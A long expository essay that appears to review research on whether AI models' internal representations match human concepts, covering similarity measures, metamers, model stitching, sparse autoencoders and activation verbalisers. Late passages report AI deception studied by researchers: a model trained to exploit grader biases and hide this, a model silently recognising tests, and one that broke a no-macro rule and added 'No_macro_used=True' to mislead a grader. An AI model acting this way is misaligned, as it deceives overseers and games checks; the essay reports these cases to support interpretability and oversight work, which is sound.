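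This is also a problem for the view that a system's geometry is its representation, so that two systems with the same geometry represent things alike. On that view, whether they represent things alike would depend on whether someone tested them on bicycles or aeroplanes.

More photographs from the same source don't help much, because they usually contain the same coincidences. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* therefore calls for experiments that deliberately alter the images. If the score stays high, the agreement didn't come from the coincidence the new images removed, though another may remain.

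Comparing decisions instead of whole geometries may also help. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) decodes a decision from each system's internal activity for every image and correlates the systems' decisions across images. This leaves out information irrelevant to the task, but the researcher supplies the decoder, and the system itself may use different information to reach its decision.

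A researcher with several candidate models can also search for inputs that the models classify differently. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte introduced these "controversial stimuli" in 2020. A program adjusts an image until, for example, one network confidently classifies it as a 3 and another confidently classifies it as a 7. People then judge which digits they see. If they see a 3, the second network has failed as a model of human vision, even if it did well on ordinary digits, which all the models classify the same way.

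The researchers did this with handwritten digits and with small photographs of objects. Networks that had learned what images of each class look like predicted people's judgements better than networks that had learned only to assign labels, but no network fully explained the judgements. A model that does well on this test resembles people more than the other models do on the points where the models differ. The test can't rule out a mistake that all the models share. It also compares only answers, so two systems could reach the same answer by different means.

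### Inputs that a network cannot tell apart

Two inputs that differ physically but produce the same response in a system are called metamers. For people, a suitable mixture of red and green light looks the same as pure yellow light. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, created metamers for networks and tested whether people could recognise them:

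1. They chose a photograph *x*₀ and recorded the activations *h*(*x*₀) at one layer of a network.
2. They started from an image *x* of random noise.
3. They kept the network's weights fixed and adjusted the pixels of *x* to reduce ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*₀)‖ / ‖*h*(*x*₀)‖.
4. They accepted the result only if the activations matched far better than those of two random photographs, and if the network assigned both images to the same class.
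5. They showed the result to people, who chose one of 16 categories.

The later layers receive only this layer's output, so they must also respond to both images in nearly the same way. If the network discards only details that people don't need for recognition, people should still recognise the picture.

People mostly couldn't recognise the metamers. The researchers tested ten image recognisers, including the models that then ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark for predicting brain activity. Metamers from early layers looked much like the original photographs. People's accuracy fell for metamers from later layers and was close to chance for those from the last layers, although the networks still recognised the images equally well. Many of these images looked like noise. Two speech networks gave the same result when listeners had to identify a word from 793 possibilities. So did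 networks trained without labels, which means that training on labelled categories can't be the whole explanation.

Some changes to training or design made the metamers easier to recognise, but late-layer metamers remained much harder to recognise than natural images in every model. These changes did not always improve the models' predictions of brain activity. A brain benchmark that uses only natural images can fail to reveal the problem, because it contains none of the strange images that the network treats as equivalent to them.

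Other networks often failed to recognise a model's metamers too, and their accuracy predicted people's accuracy well. Each network therefore seems insensitive to differences that affect both people and other networks. This fits Mahner and colleagues' finding that a vision model's geometry contains many dimensions that other models lack.

Although a radiologist will never see an image of optimised noise, the test is relevant to ordinary images too. Whatever the network uses to recognise a dog is also present in a picture in which no person can see one, so "the network detected a dog" is less informative than it seems. The poor recognition persisted with every search method the researchers tried.

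Feather and colleagues describe recognisable metamers as a necessary condition for a model of human perception. If a network met this condition, we could conclude that it doesn't discard anything people need for the task, but it might still respond to many differences that people ignore, such as a single altered pixel.

### Removing the parts that resemble a brain

Researchers can use metamers to learn what information reaches a layer, and can remove parts of a network to learn which ones its behaviour depends on. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) removed attention heads from 17 language models with 3 to 72 billion weights. A large model has thousands of these heads, each of which gathers information from selected earlier words.

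The task was to complete a sequence such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. In an earlier experiment, people had solved 400 such puzzles, made of icons in eight patterns, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The researchers averaged the signal from the front of the head over the 600 milliseconds after each time the eyes settled on an icon. They then compared the eight patterns in pairs, which gave a table of 28 distances for the human data. The models received three solved examples and then the same kinds of puzzle, with words or symbols in place of icons.

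Pinier and colleagues then ranked every head in three ways:

- **Brain score:** how well the head's distances between the eight patterns correlate with the human ones.
- **Patching score:** how much the head helps to produce the right answer. The researchers scramble the pattern in a prompt, insert the head's average output from intact prompts, and measure how far the probability of the right answer rises. The heads with the highest scores are called function-vector heads.
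- **Concept score:** how consistently the head represents a pattern across English words, German words and symbols, and across two ways of answering.

Finally, they removed heads in the order of each ranking by setting each head's output to zero, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of randomly chosen heads. The table gives the largest difference for each ranking, averaged over the 17 models.

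| Heads removed first | Extra loss of accuracy, in percentage points | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Function-vector heads | 42.6 | 12.5% |
| Concept heads | 20.7 | 19.5% |
| Brain-like heads | 12.8 | 24.5% |

Removing the 125 heads with the highest patching scores, out of 5,120, reduced Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy from 71.5 per cent to below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Removing brain-like heads from the same model did about as much damage as removing random ones. Across all the models tested, removing brain-like heads did more damage than random removal in 15 of 17. But the correlation between brain score and patching score averaged only 0.017, so how closely a head resembled the brain recordings was almost no help in predicting how much it contributed to the answer.

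An even clearer case is a type of head that attends to the symbol that appears only once, such as the B in AAABAAA, which the researchers call a novelty head. In all 17 models, the attention of these heads correlated with where people looked, at 0.37 on average. Yet Llama-3.1-70B still scored 63.5 per cent after 800 of them were removed, whereas removing 800 random heads typically brought it below 50 per cent. The match with human gaze is also ambiguous, because in five of the eight patterns the only symbol that appears once is also the correct answer. People may have looked at it because it was unique or because it was the answer.

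The contrast in the table is partly expected, because the researchers chose the function-vector heads by intervening on the same kind of task. The comparison with random heads is fairer to the brain-like ones. The brain ranking was also rough, since it relied on 28 distances from one averaged signal, and errors in the ranking would hide part of any real effect. Pinier and colleagues add that removing a head may do little harm because other heads perform the same function. Their experiment is good evidence that this brain score does poorly at identifying the parts of the model that solve this task, but other recordings might pick out different heads.

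### Training a model to match the brain less well

Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They changed whole models, instead of removing components, so that the models' representations predicted brain activity poorly. They used three small language models, the largest with about a billion weights, and fMRI recordings of eight people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter novel and six others reading stories from a radio programme.

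Each model continued training to predict words in the text, while an added component was trained to predict the reader's brain activity from the model's representations. Whenever this component found a useful signal, training changed the rest of the model to make that signal less useful. A control model went through the same training with the brain images in shuffled order, so there was no real link between text and brain activity to remove. The researchers compared only pairs of models that were about equally good at predicting words but differed in how well they predicted brain activity.

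Across more than 200 tests of grammar, meaning and other aspects of language, the control models more often scored higher than the models trained to remove brain-related information. The difference was significant for two of the three models on both sets of recordings. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance on the novel (*p* = 0.055) and was inconsistent on the stories, where the training had removed less of the brain-related information. Models trained instead to predict brain activity better outperformed the controls in every setting, but did not always outperform the original model.

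Merlin and Toneva conclude that a match with the brain is important for linguistic competence, but in each test they trained a small classifier to read a linguistic property from the model's representations. Lower scores mean that the property became harder to read, but the model may still have used it and written just as well. The models being compared predicted words about equally well. The experiment therefore supports the narrower claim that the information that predicts brain activity overlaps with information about language.

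That claim is compatible with the results on attention heads. Information can matter to a model as a whole even if the heads whose geometry looks most human aren't the ones that produce the answer. Pinier and colleagues also don't think the two studies necessarily conflict, because they used different brain data, interventions and measures of success. They cite another study in which the units that responded most strongly to language both affected a model's performance and matched brain activity better than random units did. So how closely brain resemblance and causal use go together seems to depend on the units and task studied.

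If removing a component changes a behaviour in the expected way, we can conclude that the behaviour depends on that component for those inputs. Researchers use similar interventions to check written descriptions of a model's states. But showing that a machine and a person use information in the same way also requires evidence about the person. Researchers cannot remove a radiologist's concept of a drain, but they can erase the drain from an X-ray and see whether her answer and the network's change together.

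### Joining two networks

Researchers can also replace part of a network with part of another, which is called model stitching. They take the early layers of network A (the sender) and the later layers of network B (the receiver), and connect them with a simple map *s*. For an input *x*, the combined network computes

*B*later(*s*(*A*early(*x*))).

Training adjusts only *s*. If the combined network is at least as accurate as B was on its own, the two networks count as compatible at that layer. The usual reasoning is that B's later layers could not use A's representations unless these carried information similar to B's own.

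Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, found that this reasoning fails. Their receiver network recognised greyscale handwritten digits with 99.0 per cent accuracy. Their sender network had learned to classify plain coloured images, with one colour for each of ten classes and no digits. They trained and tested the connection between the two on the coloured images. The combined network was 100 per cent accurate at every layer they tried, although its later layers came from a network that had learned only from the shapes of digits.

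Smith and colleagues again found full compatibility when they replaced the sender with ten clusters of random numbers, one for each class, and fed these through a trained connection into a digit recogniser. They also stitched a network trained on birdsong to one trained on photographs.

A little algebra explains why this is so easy. Let *a*₁ to *a*₁₀ be the sender's average vectors for the ten classes, and *r*₁ to *r*₁₀ the receiver's. If none of the sender's ten vectors is a weighted mix of the others, which is practically certain for random vectors in hundreds of dimensions, there is a table of weights *S* such that

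*a*ᵢ*S* = *r*ᵢ for every class *i*.

The map can therefore send "red" to the place the receiver decodes as a zero and "green" to the place it decodes as a one. It works as a codebook whose pairings are determined by the labels used in training.

In these experiments, the connection was trained on a different task from the receiver's, which a defender of stitching could object to. Smith and colleagues had also followed the usual procedure, using coloured digits whose colour and shape each identified the class. A network that relied on colour was fully compatible with one that relied on shape. The colour network may have passed on some information about shape without using it, so they then used images that contained no shapes.

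*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proves that a similarity score related to CKA can limit the error stitching causes, so well-aligned spaces should stitch well. The results with colours and noise show that spaces can also stitch well without being well aligned. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* accepts this criticism and attributes the problem to ordinary stitching not accounting for which input changes each network ignores. Its stricter method trains the connection to reproduce both the right answers and the receiver's activations from the join up to its second-last layer. The paper argues that matching only the activations at the join would be too strict, because it also penalises differences that don't affect later layers.

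Successful ordinary stitching therefore shows only that a simple map can put the sender's categories into a form the receiver can use. Similarly, if developers adjusted a machine-to-human translation only until people gave the right answers, it could succeed without telling them what the network had detected. For example, it might present the network's state for "drain" to the radiologist as "collapsed lung". She would be right about treated patients whose lungs were still collapsed, but she would send home an untreated patient with a collapsed lung because there was no drain for the network to detect.

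## Turning a model's internal states into words people can read

When a radiologist reads "this flag depends on the chest drain," the words "chest drain" name an internal state of the network. The name helps her only if that state varies with what she calls a drain. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) formalize this requirement in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*. They hold that a person and a machine can communicate in symbols if the person's names for their own concepts keep their meaning when applied to the machine's concepts.

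### When a name carries over

Marconato and colleagues imagine that the person has a knob for each of her concepts. Turning a knob changes that concept in the world, such as the size of an object in a picture, and she watches how the machine's numbers respond. She can give one of those numbers, *M*, the name of her concept *G* if

*M* = μ(*G*, noise)

and the function μ meets two requirements. Apart from the noise, *M* must stay the same while *G* is fixed, even if someone changes every other concept. And as *G* increases, the average of *M* must either always rise or always fall.

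The requirement about rising and falling excludes scales that put values out of order. Suppose a network's score for the gap around a collapsed lung is 0.2 at 1 cm, 0.9 at 2 cm and 0.4 at 3 cm. The score depends only on the gap, but a doctor who learns that the score has risen can't tell whether the gap has grown.

If *M* changes while *G* stays fixed, information about another concept has leaked into *M*. In this invented example, a network's "drain" score also depends slightly on where the X-ray was taken.

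| Place | Score without a drain | Score with a drain |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray room | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Patient's bedside | 0.1 | 1.1 |

A cut-off of 0.5 correctly detects every drain, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal a problem. But later layers can also use the score to distinguish patients who were too ill to leave the bed. If the network flags every patient with a score of 0.1 or more, the flag depends on the "drain" score, but some flagged patients have no drain.

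Leakage can occur even when people label every concept during training. Marconato and colleagues describe a network trained to output the shape and size of white figures, all at the centre of the picture. When figures later appeared near one of two opposite corners, a classifier given only the "shape" and "size" outputs identified the correct corner more often than expected by chance.

Representational alignment between a model and humans doesn't guarantee that human words will fit the model's internal directions. Rotating a space keeps all its distances but can leave each axis representing a mix of features, such as drains and bedside X-rays, so a high similarity score doesn't show which directions, if any, should be named.

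### Starting from the word

One way to find such a direction is to begin with a concept that people already have. For the chest drain, a researcher would take these steps:

1. Collect X-rays that people have labelled as showing a drain or not.
2. Record the network's activations *h* for each image at one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier, which finds weights *v* and a constant *b* so that *v*·*h* + *b* is positive for images with a drain and negative for the others.
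4. Use *v* as the concept direction, and measure how much the network's answer changes when *h* moves a little way along it.

Roughly speaking, people who use TCAV, a method from 2018, supply both the concept and the word, so the network's geometry doesn't need to resemble theirs. The method only needs the concept to vary along a straight line in the network's space.

The direction's meaning depends on the labeled examples, including any coincidences in them. If every image with a drain was taken at a bedside, the classifier could find a direction for bedside X-rays, and the researcher would still call it "drain". The method also can't find a concept that nobody has labeled.

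### Starting from the direction

Sparse autoencoders work in the opposite order. They find directions first, and people or other models name them afterwards. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, researchers turned to them because a language model seems to represent more features than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in many features. A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

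*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … , with most of the *a*ᵢ equal to zero.

Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using too many directions at once, but it doesn't reward directions that people can understand. To name a direction, a person or a language model looks at the inputs where its coefficient is largest and writes down what those inputs have in common.

This step assumes a shared geometry, though only locally. Whoever writes the label has to notice the similarity among those inputs that the direction responds to. A label can fit most examples and still be wrong, as shown by the dimension Mahner and colleagues found that was high for some animals and for cages.

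Researchers test a label by using it to predict where the direction will be active in new text. Šekrst and Geld point out that a label for something merely correlated with the feature can pass this test and then fail on different data. Changing the feature is a stronger test. They describe an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model made by Anthropic, had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When researchers replaced a feature labelled "Texas" with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. (The features came from a related type of network that imitates the original model.)

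*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a language model to write labels from the directions alone, without example inputs. If a direction comes from a different model, an adapter first maps it into the label-writing model's space, so the method assumes that directions can be translated between the two spaces.

### Decoders that write sentences

A label of one or two words can't describe a plan or a suspicion. Activation-to-text decoders, also called verbalisers, take a model's activations as input and produce whole sentences. Patchscopes, from 2024, inserts an activation into a second prompt, such as "The name of the city is", and uses a language model to complete it. This needs no training if the activation comes from the same model. Otherwise, researchers fit a linear map with a shift between the two models' activation spaces. LatentQA trains the decoder on activations paired with questions and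 answers about them.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained LatentQA-style decoders on more varied tasks, including classification and predicting the text around an activation, then tested them on unfamiliar problems. In one test, a model had learned to play Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without ever using it. An activation oracle could name both the game and the secret word, "tree". However, the person asking has to know what to ask, and the question can suggest an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that rewording a question shifted their own oracles' scores by up to 10 per cent.

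The method they propose, the natural language autoencoder, needs no questions. It joins two copies of the model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives one activation *h* in place of a word and writes a short description.
2. The reconstructor, cut off at the layer that *h* came from, reads only the description and produces a vector *ĥ*.
3. Training adjusts both copies to reduce ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². The verbaliser tries several descriptions and learns to prefer those from which the reconstructor recovers *h* best.

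For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations. But this objective does not require the text to be readable, or even related to what *h* represents. The human words come mainly from a preliminary stage, in which Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and wrote what a language model would need to be "thinking about" at that point. The researchers trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, then penalised it for drifting too far from the resulting style.

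The decoder starts as a copy of the model it describes, so this method doesn't depend on separately trained models converging on similar representations. But without further training, the copy writes nonsense when given an activation from a middle layer, because that layer's latent space differs from the space of word inputs.

### Whether the description adds anything to the input

A decoder can produce a true and fluent description without revealing anything about the model's internal processing. If an activation contains enough of the original text, the decoder can recover the text and answer from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They define privileged information as what someone can learn by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting it.

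They began with questions from earlier studies, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. For comparison, they gave the same language model the original text and the question, but no activations. The table shows average accuracy over six sets of questions.

| Method | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA decoder | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

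Neither decoder did better on average than the model that saw only the text, so high scores on these questions can't show that a decoder reveals anything a model couldn't work out from the text alone.

Li and colleagues trained another program to reconstruct the input from Llama 3's activations, to check whether a decoder could have recovered the text. A language model that read only these imperfect reconstructions also averaged about 64 per cent. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) similarly reports that a small text-reconstruction model decoded larger models' activations better than verbalisers did.

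A fairer test needs facts that the model under study has learned but the decoder hasn't. Li and colleagues invented people with details such as favourite foods, sports and board games, and trained the model on their biographies. When the details matched what one would guess from a person's name, the LatentQA decoder named the right country 72 per cent of the time. When they shuffled the details among the people, this fell to 3 per cent. When they made up both the names and the details, LatentQA and Patchscopes scored zero on all six questions, although the model had learned the facts.

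Li and colleagues also tried the reverse, training the decoder on the invented people but not the model under study. The model's internal states then held no information about these people, yet the decoders answered correctly 12 to 50 per cent of the time. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some correct answers could have been lucky guesses, but the researchers conclude that the decoders were using their own knowledge.

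It is less clear how much the zeros show about activations in general. In a later test with at most ten possible answers per question, simple classifiers trained directly on the activations were right only 18 to 38 per cent of the time, so the facts may have been hard for any method to read at that point in the model. Li and colleagues also used fairly small models, with about 8 billion weights, and decoders that predate activation oracles.

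In one of their experiments, a LatentQA decoder built from Llama 3 scored 41 to 84 per cent on Llama 3's activations, while a decoder built from Ministral and trained on the same activations scored only 0 to 20 per cent. The comparison used a single layer, and more training might have helped, but the result gives little support to the idea that shared geometry lets any capable model easily decode another's states.

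### Planted secrets

Taboo models provide a better test of whether decoders can go beyond the input, because researchers can give the same text to models with different secret words. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested three fine-tuned copies of each model this way, using a verbaliser trained only on the original. The verbaliser produced a different answer for each copy. Reconstructing the prompt can't explain these differences, since the prompt was the same for all three copies.

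In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activation from each Taboo model's and had a verbaliser describe the difference. The verbaliser recovered the secret word for most of the models. Verbalisers also generally still worked on lightly fine-tuned copies of their models, and quality dropped noticeably only for the largest model. Shared geometry seems to help here, but the copies share it with the original because they came from the same weights.

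These results answer part of Li and colleagues' criticism. Newer decoders can detect something about a model that isn't in its input. But a single word that shapes everything a model does is probably easier to detect than one fact among thousands.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their method on a model that Marks and colleagues had earlier trained to keep a more complicated secret. This version of Claude Haiku 3.5 had been trained on invented research documents about 52 biases in the programs that score AI answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit most of these biases and conceal this. An automated investigator with a natural language autoencoder could discover the secret without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. However, the verbaliser had started as a copy of the same model, so some of the knowledge could have come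 from its own weights instead of the activation. This is a problem if the description is supposed to report what the model was representing at a particular moment, though it hardly matters for uncovering the secret.

### Identifying a state without describing it

Accurate reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true. Suppose the verbaliser writes "monitor wire" whenever the X-ray network is in its drain state, and the reconstructor has learned to turn "monitor wire" back into that state. The reconstruction would be perfect even though the description was false. Šekrst and Geld's main objection is that a sentence can identify an activation without explaining what the activation does. Training can make a codebook work regardless of what its words mean, which is the same problem Smith and colleagues found when they joined unrelated networks.

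*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence from a similar decoder built by Chalnev. The decoder's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. But simple linear classifiers were better at extracting particular properties from the same activations, and Chalnev took the high score mainly as a sign that the reconstruction was working.

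Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their verbalisers often made false claims about the input, and that further training didn't reduce the rate. Most errors were in the details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description got the general subject right but named a source the text didn't mention. Deleting a true claim from a description usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not consistently enough to use this as a test of individual claims. The researchers recommend trusting broad themes, especially those that recur at several neighbouring words. Nobody can measure the error rate for claims about the model's reasoning in the same way, because there is no text to compare them with.

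Steering tests this more directly. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the verbaliser's description mentioned this plan. The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time. A sceptic might say adding a "mouse" vector simply makes the word "mouse" more likely.

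Another experiment avoids that objection. The researchers asked the model for an odd number, but the prompt also contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. When they changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description of the model's internal state and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, it gave odd numbers more often, although the edit didn't name any number. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice, but say it could be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards one output rather than a belief about rewards. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the original behaviour was sensitive to small details and couldn't be reproduced through Anthropic's public service.

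The same ambiguity arises when researchers doing safety testing check whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Using natural language autoencoders, researchers found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test in more than 5 per cent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned it. The signs became less common, or stayed about as common, when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing artificial-looking prompts would change in the same way, whether or not the model believed it was being tested.

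Descriptions of a model's internal states can still be useful before anyone has established what they refer to. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions repeatedly mentioned a Russian-speaking user. This led the researchers to look for, and find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

### The states a model can put into words

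A model may have states that no decoder can describe accurately because they don't correspond to anything the model could express. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the states that Claude models can put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in an activation affects the words the model will produce then or later. For each layer, it computes

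*J* = average of (change in the final layer) / (small change in this layer),

where the average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by *J*, and then by the weights that normally turn the last layer into word scores, gives a ranked list of words. Averaging matters because a state may lead to a particular word in one prompt only by coincidence. The human words therefore come from the model's own vocabulary, and nobody has to train a decoder or label examples.

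For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list at the middle layers included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, similar swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Only about 25 of these word directions were typically active at once. Together they accounted for less than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations, but they largely determined what the model could report. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the representation of each concept into a part made up of word directions, which accounted for 6 or 7 per cent of its variance, and a remainder. When they replaced the word-direction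 part with another concept's, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers 59 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent when they replaced the remainder.

Some of this follows from the method, since Gurnee and colleagues defined the directions by their effect on words. More surprisingly, the same directions also affect silent reasoning, while other tasks hardly depend on them. In one test, the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The model must therefore also represent the language in a form that the swap didn't change.

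A person who asked this altered model about the passage would get a false answer about information the model was still using correctly. More generally, a description of the word directions leaves out the processing behind tasks such as continuing a text or judging its sentiment. The model could still do these tasks after the researchers removed its most active word directions, although its accuracy on problems with an unspoken intermediate step fell to nearly zero.

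The low variance of reportable states also limits what similarity scores can show. Lampinen and colleagues showed that RSA and CKA mostly reflect the features that take up the most variance. A model could therefore score highly against a human geometry mainly because of states it can't report, or score poorly even though its reportable states matched human concepts well.

The boundary between what the model can and can't put into words is still approximate. The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token (a word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary), and its results are mostly meaningless in the first third of the layers. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends this kind of reading to longer phrases and checks that the ranking of candidate phrases changes when researchers replace the model's state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say a model with a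 hidden trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to express the trigger, even if other methods could detect it.

### Messages that people can't read

Models can also pass information to one another in text that means nothing to people. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they prompted a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then trained a "student" model on the teacher's numbers, which contained no mention of cats. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes gave answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

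The effect depended on the two models sharing a starting point, and a short calculation suggests why. Suppose both begin with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount δ. Let *A* be the table of how strongly each output for a given input responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs change by *A*δ, and a training step that moves the student's outputs towards the teacher's changes the student's weights by *sA*ᵀ*A*δ, where *s* is the step size. The part of this change that points along δ is proportional to

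δ·(*sA*ᵀ*A*δ) = *s*‖*A*δ‖²,

which is never negative. Training on numbers can therefore move the student towards the teacher's weights, and so towards its other traits. A student with different starting weights has a different table *A*, so the square disappears and the step may point in any direction.

Other researchers have found subliminal learning in small open models from two developers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small addition to the weights. If that is right, the effect may be less general than it first appeared. It is hard to check whether LoRA explains Cloud and colleagues' results with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

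Two machines that share a starting point may share a code that people lack. This is a particular concern for natural language autoencoders, whose two halves begin as copies of the same model. The verbaliser could hide information in word choice or order that only the reconstructor can use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. The researchers still think much longer training might eventually produce a hidden code.

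### Shared words and honest speakers

Even if every word meant the same to a machine and its reader, the machine could still make false statements. Agreement on what "drain" means doesn't determine when the machine will produce the word. Lying requires shared meanings, because a false statement can mislead only someone who understands it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had instructions to complete a programming task without macros, which are stored sequences of commands, but it used one and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its program. Any programmer would understand the line correctly and be misled by it. The verbaliser, working from the model's activations, described the line as a way to mislead a presumed grader, although the model's written output didn't mention this plan.

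A separate decoder, or verbaliser, may be more informative than asking the model. Training rewards the verbaliser for capturing the activation, not for pleasing a reader or protecting the model, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that its reports might be honest even when the model's are not. But these reports can still be wrong, and training rewards a false description as much as a true one if both lead to the same reconstruction.

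Training a machine to explain itself can also make its statements less informative. Suppose the X-ray network bases 70 of every 100 flags on the edge of the lung and 30 on the drain. If its developers reward explanations that radiologists approve of, it may learn to write "edge of the lung" every time. The words would have their usual meanings and the explanation would be true for 70 of the 100 flags, but a radiologist could not use it to tell which 30 to distrust.

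## Whether people understand a machine better when its concepts match theirs

A radiologist has understood the message "this flag depends on the chest drain" if she can use it to predict what the network will do with new X-rays. Researchers could test this by giving the message to one group of doctors but not another, then counting how many of the network's errors each group predicts. If doctors with the message predict 80 of 100 errors and doctors without it predict 50, the message has communicated something, regardless of how well the two geometries match. Most research on shared concepts instead measures how well the machine learns or how often it agrees with people. Only a few experiments have tested people as the learners.

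### Concepts before values

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that people and AI systems must share concepts before they can share values. In one of its examples, young children watch someone pour equal amounts of liquid into a tall glass and a wide one, and believe that the tall glass holds more. A child and an adult may both want to share juice fairly and still disagree about who got more, because the child lacks the adult's concept of volume. The paper's AI examples include an image recogniser that had learned to apply the word "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves, and a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian. According to the paper, the car had no concept of somebody crossing the road outside a marked crossing.

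Rane and colleagues also use an argument from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", "attached part of a rabbit" or "stage in the life of a rabbit". The speaker's behaviour fits all three, so the linguist can't tell from it which meaning is right. They conclude that a language model's fluent use of a word doesn't show that the word means the same thing to the model as it does to us.

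The juice example supports Rane and colleagues' claim, since a shared value leads to different actions when the concepts differ. Quine's argument helps less, because it also applies to two adults, who usually understand each other well enough. The researchers answer that people can assume more about one another because they have similar bodies and experiences, so the standard of proof should be higher for a machine. That is reasonable, but it means the real reason for doubt is the lack of shared experience.

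"Before" may also be too strong. The child and the adult will agree about fair shares whenever the glasses have the same shape. Two parties can act on a common value if their concepts match wherever a difference would change the decision. An overall similarity score doesn't measure whether they match in those cases.

### What a mismatch costs the receiver

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, calculated the effect of a mismatch in an imaginary game. Alice and Bob know the same objects, but each arranges them in their own latent space. Alice sees a new object that Bob can't see, and helps him place it in his space by answering questions such as "Is it closer to the dog than to the truck?" Her answers are based on her own geometry, so they mislead Bob wherever his differs.

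If the geometries disagree on a share ε of these comparisons, the game is equivalent to sending yes-or-no answers down a faulty line that reverses each one with probability ε. Information theory gives the most that each answer can convey, in bits:

*C* = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε).

Bob therefore needs at least 1/*C* answers for each one he would need from a perfectly matched partner.

| Comparisons on which they agree | Bits per answer (*C*) | Answers needed in place of one |
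|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |

A partner who agrees with a listener 10 per cent of the time is as useful as one who agrees 90 per cent of the time, because the listener can reverse every answer. Sucholutsky and Griffiths therefore predicted a U-shaped relation between a model's alignment with people and its ability to learn a new category from a handful of examples (few-shot learning). Low alignment helps only if the listener knows that most answers are reversed, and a radiologist would be unlikely to read a model's message as its opposite.

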